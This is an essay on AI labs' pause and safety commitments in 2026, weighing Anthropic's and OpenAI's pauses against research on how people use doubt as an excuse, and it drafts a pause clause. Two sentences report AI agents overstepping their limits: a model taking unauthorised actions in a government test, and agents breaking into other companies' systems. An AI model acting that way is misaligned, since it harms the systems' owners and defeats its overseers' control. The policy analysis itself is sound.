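UNN reports that by November 30, Anthropic had suspended general releases, postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and moved its next model's early training from November to January. It continued smaller-scale research and kept selling existing models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier.

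The company used the time to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and Scripps News quotes him as calling the delays "costly".

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The company had also disclosed the delay to investors in its October filing for a stock market listing, which described it as a business risk of "more than a month". The blog accepts that something probably moved, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The filing is reasonable evidence of a delay, but not of how much Anthropic gave up.

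| | OpenAI, August | Four companies, September 12 | Anthropic, November 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Astra work below the new security standard, two weeks of reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | Nothing | General releases of new frontier models, and early training of the next one |
| Other training | Smaller runs and some Astra training continued | No change | Smaller-scale research continued |
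| Internal use | Continued for Astra work that met the standard | No change | Continued, with one full deployment postponed and a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones |
| Limited access | Planned for government agencies and selected safety organisations | No change | Outside the halt, which covered general release |
| What would end it | Meeting the security standard; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | Nothing to end | For training, enough progress by the January review; for releases, better filters against misuse |
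| Did a prior commitment require it? | In part | No | No, since Amodei calls the steps voluntary |

### Did Anthropic need the promise it dropped?

In February, Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause, but by November it had halted general releases. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks during the summer, after one of its models took unauthorised actions in a British government test. With its decision to withhold Mythos in April, that makes three costly acts of restraint in a year, and its policy seems to have required none of them.

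This partly supports critics of formal commitments. Anthropic stopped without a written rule requiring it to, which left it free to choose pauses that did some good. According to UNN, the November delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Under the old policy, the threat of a long pause might also have made it slower to admit that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

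But the same comparison can support the opposite conclusion. The old promise could have required Anthropic to stop for as long as its safeguards fell short. Since then, Anthropic has stopped for only a few weeks at a time, on its own terms, and nothing in 2026 suggests that it would volunteer for the longer pause. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, and asks why Amodei is confident that he would notice. A written threshold and an outside judge would leave people less dependent on trusting that he would. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

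The cause of the November halt is also unclear. OpenAI had cancelled a release in September, so Anthropic had less to lose by waiting. In the two-firm example, this would reduce the 6 points that a firm loses by pausing alone. Legislators were also threatening to act, with Senator Bernie Sanders pushing for a compulsory pause, and Anthropic had just listed its shares, which gave it reasons to look responsible. If rivals speed up again and legislators lose interest, Anthropic may behave differently.

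OpenAI, by contrast, did have a rule. Its staff concluded one evening that they couldn't rule out the Critical level, and the company announced this and its first restrictions the next day. The written threshold probably made that easier, since nobody had to argue from scratch about whether such a result mattered. It didn't lead to a long pause, which its wording didn't require.

On balance, the year's events suggest that companies will keep short, limited pauses, especially after a visible accident, but they provide almost no evidence about long ones. A formal commitment seems most useful for making short pauses automatic and visible to outsiders, and much less useful if it requires an indefinite stop that its makers don't expect to carry out. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a post in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes for something similar and expects voluntary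 slowdowns to become common until the companies have shared safety standards.

### A pause clause for the directors

The directors of the imaginary company could write their pause condition as follows:

1. **Trigger.** The clause applies if a model reaches an outside system without permission, or if the testing laboratory can no longer rule out that the model has crossed a listed danger threshold.
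2. **Scope.** Within an hour, the company stops training the model and using it internally, except for work on the fault itself.
3. **Length.** The pause lasts 14 days. It then renews every 14 days until the laboratory agrees in writing that the company has dealt with the problem.
4. **Exit.** After three months, the directors may restart without the laboratory's agreement, but only if they publish its objections and give up a year's bonuses.
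5. **Publication.** The laboratory announces the start and end of each pause within two days, and lists the work that continued.

The second trigger covers the grey zone by making doubt enough for a short pause. Two weeks is about as long as OpenAI's pause in August, so the directors have some reason to think they would keep to it. Renewals can make the pause much longer, but nobody has to promise a year-long pause at the outset. Without the exit, a laboratory could block the company forever, which might make the laboratory too nervous to object at all and the directors too nervous to sign.

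For a longer pause, they could add a conditional clause covering the two nearest rivals. It should name the rivals, require each company to admit evaluators who can see what its computers are training, and state how quickly the others may resume if one cheats. Before they sign, the directors should estimate how many customers a firm outside the agreement would take from them each month. If they could not bear that loss for the length of the pause, they will break the agreement too, and should ask for a law instead.

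They should also rehearse the one-hour stop on an ordinary training run. If it takes their staff three hours, as something similar nearly did at OpenAI, they can fix the procedure or change the time limit before anything goes wrong.

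## Tell justified hedging from an excuse

The directors of the imaginary company may have chosen their six-week promise in good faith, or they may have wanted an early release all along and looked for a respectable reason. Either way, they would give outsiders much the same explanation about realism and uncertainty. Experiments on generosity show that people readily use real doubt as an excuse, and suggest a way to detect when they do.

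### A 5 percent risk to the Red Cross

In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) asked 100 Stanford undergraduates to choose repeatedly between payments to themselves and payments to the American Red Cross. She first found the donation that each student valued as much as $10 for themselves, which averaged about $17. Forty-two students wouldn't give up $10 even for a $30 donation, and one answered inconsistently, so her main results cover the other 57.

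She then made some of the payments risky. Suppose a student values a $16 donation to the Red Cross as much as $10 for herself, and the donation now has a 5 percent chance of never arriving. On average, students marked down a donation like this by 8 percent when they compared it with a smaller but certain donation, and by 32 percent when they compared it with cash for themselves. This student would therefore prefer any sum above about $6.80 for herself, although the risk to the Red Cross is the same in both comparisons.

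The students also became more willing to take risks with their own payment. They valued a 50 percent chance of $10 at about half the full amount when the alternative was cash, and at about 60 percent when the alternative was a donation. Exley points out that distrust of the experimenter to pass on risky donations can't explain this. Whether the risk was to the donation or to their own payment, the students' attitude to it shifted in whichever direction let them choose their own payment more often.

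*Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment in Pittsburgh with a local children's hospital as the charity. Averaged over all levels of risk, Exley's students had valued risky donations 9.8 percentage points lower when their own money was at stake, compared with 4.7 points in Pittsburgh. The Pittsburgh participants' attitude to their own risks changed by only 2.1 points, which could easily have been chance. People do seem to use a charity's risk as an excuse, but probably less than Exley found.

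### One click away

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave people an even simpler excuse. According to Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, each participant could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5, and 74 percent chose the equal split under these terms.

In a second version, participants couldn't see what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case taking the $6 would also be better for the stranger. Participants could click a button to find out for free. Forty-four percent didn't click, and 86 percent of those took the $6. Among people who clicked and found that taking the $6 would hurt the stranger, only 25 percent took it.

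This result has held up better. Among participants whose interests conflicted with the other party's, hiding the payments raised the share of selfish choices from about a quarter to 63 percent in the original experiment, and from 17 to 55 percent when Ahumada and colleagues repeated it with 213 people. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 participants and found that 40 percent avoided information they could easily have had. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it.

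The behaviour varies a lot, though. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) compared 14 studies, in which the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent. Some other studies, including one in Norway, found no effect. Small changes to the screen can matter, such as whether people have to click to see the information or to avoid it.

More charitably, Spiekermann suggests that some participants sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they don't know whom they would hurt. That seems reasonable if nobody can find out, but not if they could find out with one click. Spiekermann argues that people have a duty to look when looking is easy and likely to lead to a better choice. An AI developer that reports "we can't tell whether the model is dangerous" has a much stronger defense if it has run the obvious tests than if it has put them off.

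### Change who benefits and nothing else

In each of these experiments, the researcher leaves the doubt as it is, changes only whether it is useful to the person choosing, and checks whether the person's judgement changes. If the judgement stays the same, the person probably believes in the doubt. Exley and Kessler (2024) used a similar method in *Motivated Errors* to study mistakes that look honest. They report that, across three sets of experiments with thousands of people, the mistakes disappeared or became much rarer once people had nothing to gain from them.

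One rough way to check whether incentives influenced a board's decision is to show the directors an anonymous company with the same laboratory, investor and record, and ask how many weeks of testing it should promise. If they say ten weeks for that company but six for their own, they need to explain the difference.

They should answer before they discuss their own promise. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of people stuffed the same number of envelopes for arbitrarily different rates of pay. The better-paid person in each pair then divided the joint earnings, and kept 59 percent on average. When the same people later divided money between two strangers in the same position, they still tended to favour the better-paid stranger, although they had nothing to gain. People who had never had a stake split the money equally. Those who had already favoured themselves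 had apparently come to believe in the principle that suited them.

Asking the people on the other side also helps. In another experiment that Spiekermann reports, one player proposed how to divide $10 with another and could let a coin toss decide between an equal split and keeping $8. Eighty-one percent of proposers thought the coin toss was fair, and on average they guessed that 76 percent of receivers would agree, but only 51 percent did. So the directors' feeling that the public would accept six weeks is poor evidence that it would.

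### Eight questions about a weakened promise

The following questions apply the same idea to promises outside the laboratory.

*Does the speaker create the obstacle?* G. A. Cohen's interpersonal test depends on this, because a speaker who could remove an obstacle at will is reporting it rather than justifying anything. The answer depends on who would have to act differently and whether the speaker has ever asked them to. It can mislead in two ways. A self-made obstacle can still be a good reason for a weaker commitment, as with Procrastinate, who creates her own obstacle and should still decline. And an obstacle that looks external may be partly the speaker's work. Anthropic cited a lack of political will to slow AI down, but a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes replied that developers help to create political will, and that Dario Amodei's earlier essays had made a pause seem less worth discussing.

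*Would the speaker accept the same doubt as grounds for a stronger commitment?* If nobody knows how dangerous a model is, that is at least as good a reason for a longer test as for a vaguer promise. The best evidence is whether the speaker has ever tightened a rule because of the same uncertainty. But some doubts support only a weaker promise. Directors who doubt they would hold out for twelve weeks have no reason to promise twenty, though they may have a reason to accept a larger penalty.

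Admitting a weakness early has a downside for the speaker and gives other people time to make other plans, so it matters *whether the speaker admitted it before the consequences began*. Dated drafts and minutes can show this. But the consequences begin at different times for different people. If Procrastinate says yes and then backs out a week before the review is due, she has spoken up before doing any work, but the student may already have turned away another reviewer.

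*Is this the smallest weakening that makes the promise reliable?* Someone making an excuse tends to drop other inconvenient parts of a promise along with the part they couldn't keep. It helps to ask which smaller changes the speaker considered and why they rejected each one. The comparison should be with the original promise, because a company that compares each version only with the last can pass this test every year and still end up promising almost nothing.

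*Did the speaker take on a burden in return?* A person who only wants an easier life has little reason to take one on. Outsiders can most easily check spending, staffing and delays. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026 adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. That is a lot for a company short of computing power. But a company may need to take on the burden anyway, as OpenAI probably did after its agents broke into other companies' systems.

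A speaker who expects to fail at the ideal commitment still has a duty to become more reliable, so the next question is *whether they are working to become able to keep it*. The answer depends on progress between revisions. If the directors cite a shortage of trained testers in 2026 and again in 2028, they should be able to show how many testers they helped to train in between. Visible activity can mislead, since a company can fund research for years without becoming any more likely to keep the promise.

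*Does the speaker admit to still owing the ideal?* If the speaker lowers the standard along with the promise, nobody can see the shortfall. Evidence of the admission can come from the main text of the policy and from how the speaker reacts when somebody asks for the original. However, a speaker can make the admission without meaning it, and regret isn't the same as admitting an obligation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first Responsible Scaling Policy. He also thinks it was a bad way to set safety policy, so he presumably doesn't think Anthropic still owes it to anyone.

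*Has the speaker stated what would restore the ideal?* If the reason for hedging is temporary, other people should be able to tell when it no longer applies. The best evidence that the hedging is justified is a condition that an outsider could observe, with a named person to judge whether it has been met. A condition that can never be met, such as the agreement of every AI company in the world, technically passes this test but would never restore the ideal.

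Adding up the answers as a score would be a mistake. The question about the smallest weakening matters most for deciding whether the new promise is right, because any unnecessary weakening is unjustified. The questions about who causes the obstacle and who admits the debt are mainly about blame. Timing matters most to the people who relied on the old promise.

### Three weakened promises

The table applies the questions to three cases. Procrastinate declines to review the paper, and no resolution she could make today would get the review written. Anthropic replaces its general commitment to pause with version 3.0 of its policy. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserves the right to relax its protections if a rival is less careful.

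| Question | Procrastinate | Anthropic's version 3.0 | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker make the obstacle true? | Yes | In part: it can't control its rivals, but it chooses not to fall behind them | In part, for the same reason |
| Would the same doubt support a stronger promise? | Unknown until a colleague offers to work alongside her | Sometimes: in 2025 it added protections because it couldn't rule out a danger | No: a more careful rival doesn't trigger stricter requirements |
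| Admitted before the cost arrived? | Yes | Before a pause fell due, but after people had relied on it | Yes |
| Smallest weakening? | No, if she would keep a one-hour appointment | No | Close, but it lacks a fixed minimum |
| Something costly added? | No | Some, mainly the Risk Reports | Little beyond a public announcement |
| Working towards the ideal? | Only if she is changing her habits | In part | Not as a condition of using the clause |
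| Admits to owing the ideal? | Yes, if she tells the student so | Recommends it to the whole industry, without accepting it as its own debt | Would announce the change, without accepting a debt |
| States what would restore it? | No | Yes, but outsiders can hardly check the conditions | No |
| **Verdict** | Right to decline, wrong to offer nothing else | Justified in dropping an open-ended pause, but it dropped more than that | Acceptable as an escape clause, and easy to misuse |

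Philosophers disagree about the first column because they disagree about what Procrastinate owes. The practical verdict depends on the simpler question of whether she would actually do some smaller favour.

Anthropic weakened its policy more than it needed to, partly through a change that attracted less attention than the one to its pause commitment. GovAI explains that under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a later one, at which AI progress doubles in speed. Writing the case wouldn't have made Anthropic fall behind anybody, unless it failed to make the case and had to stop. The company can fairly reply that its Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground. But its main argument, that it couldn't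 pause alone, doesn't explain why it dropped this requirement.

OpenAI's clause looks stricter than it is. An important condition is that OpenAI must judge that the overall risk of severe harm has not risen meaningfully. In its framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A change that raised the risk of a few hundred deaths might therefore meet the condition. The word "overall" also weakens the condition, because the more dangerous a rival has already made the world, the smaller OpenAI's own addition will look.

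The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment". Anyone who trusts OpenAI to judge its rivals fairly will think better of the clause, so having an outsider judge them instead would remove much of the disagreement. OpenAI may also change the wording. In May 2026 it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

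### What the disagreement over Anthropic turns on

Informed readers agree about version 3.0 more than the tone of the debate suggests. Oliver Habryka, one of Anthropic's sharpest critics, thinks the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it. GovAI also prefers the change to leaving in place a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have honoured. They differ mainly over how much blame Anthropic deserves, which depends on what it had let people believe.

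Habryka's best evidence, which Mowshowitz reproduces, is an online exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the complainant obviously hadn't read the policy. He has since maintained that he was describing where the lines were, and never claimed that they wouldn't move. Thomas thinks the exchange is a poor example, but concedes that the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. GovAI also thinks Anthropic failed to correct that impression. Since an employee, a sympathetic reviewer and a hostile critic all accept roughly the same fact, it is fairly safe to conclude that Anthropic misled people, whether or not anyone intended to.

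It is less clear when Anthropic knew that it wouldn't keep the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, asked the company's staff, and Thomas answered that employees could read early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025, more than a year before the public saw it. He doubts there was a single moment of decision, and Mowshowitz has confirmation that the board approved the change only "very recently" before its release. If Anthropic's leaders had given up on the pause by early 2025, they let people rely on an abandoned promise for a year. If they were undecided until the last few months before the release, they announced the change about as early as anyone could expect.

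Readers also disagree about whether the new policy binds Anthropic to anything. Mowshowitz thinks it contains only statements of intent, but he has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November is the closest it has come to such a pause, but six weeks is probably too short to count as extended. If Amodei prolongs the delay in January, Mowshowitz may have to reconsider.

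### Mixed motives

One objection to all these questions is that people rarely have a single motive. The students in Exley's study marked down a slightly risky donation by 8 percent when they had nothing to gain and by 32 percent when they did. About a quarter of their caution was ordinary, and the rest appeared only when caution benefited them, so it would be wrong to call their doubt simply sincere or fake.

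The same split applies to a promise. Suppose someone with no stake in the company looks at the directors' record, their investor and their rivals, and concludes that the directors could reliably keep a promise of nine weeks. We can then say, without knowing what the directors were thinking, that going from twelve weeks to nine is justified hedging and going from nine to six is an excuse.

It also helps to judge the promise rather than the promiser's character. Exley found that students who used risk as an excuse were also more likely to avoid information. But Ahumada and colleagues looked for such a link across three kinds of excuse and didn't find one, so someone who makes excuses about one thing may be straightforward about another. Not every convenient gap in someone's knowledge is deliberate, either. Grossman and Hua note that inattention may explain much of this ignorance, and that a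 few people avoid learning what they could gain because they fear it would tempt them to be selfish.

### Reasons that happen to be convenient

A self-serving reason can be sound. If Anthropic is right that pausing alone would give less careful developers the lead, the argument isn't weakened by the fact that it also pleases shareholders. But the kidnapper's premises were also true, so true premises alone don't show that a reason is more than an excuse.

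But the fact that a company gives a convenient reason is weak evidence that the reason is good. Suppose outsiders start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that competition really does rule out a longer test. Suppose also that the directors would cite competition 90 percent of the time if it did and 80 percent of the time if it didn't. Once they have cited it, outsiders should raise their estimate only to

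(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

Outsiders shouldn't dismiss the reason, because the estimate has risen slightly. They should check the reason independently of the directors, for example by asking customers whether they would leave over a six-week delay.

### Leaving room for honest correction

The strongest argument against this suspicion is that it may punish the wrong people. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post was distressed that people were attacking Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they attacked OpenAI, which the commenter thought had never taken such promises seriously. If critics treat every revision as a betrayal, companies will learn to promise nothing or to keep quiet when they can't deliver.

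Suppose a company realises it won't keep a promise. If it admits this now, criticism will do it 30 units of harm. If it stays silent and somebody finds out later, it will suffer 100 units. A company that cares only about this harm will admit the failure if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 30 percent. If critics were half as hard on early admissions, it would do so at anything above 15 percent. But if they didn't criticise admissions at all, companies could win applause for extravagant promises and withdraw them later without criticism.

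Critics should punish an early admission, but much less than a late one. Mowshowitz makes roughly this distinction when he writes that officially breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later, and that quietly changing the policy just before a release would be worse still. This also fits Habryka's view that a company can be right to abandon a promise and still have to answer for having made it.

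Critics get angry in the moment and can't easily coordinate how angry to be, so a company may do better to set the penalties itself in advance. The directors could agree to give up a year's bonus if they won't be able to complete a test and the laboratory finds out first, but only a tenth of it if they announce the problem before anyone has planned around the test.
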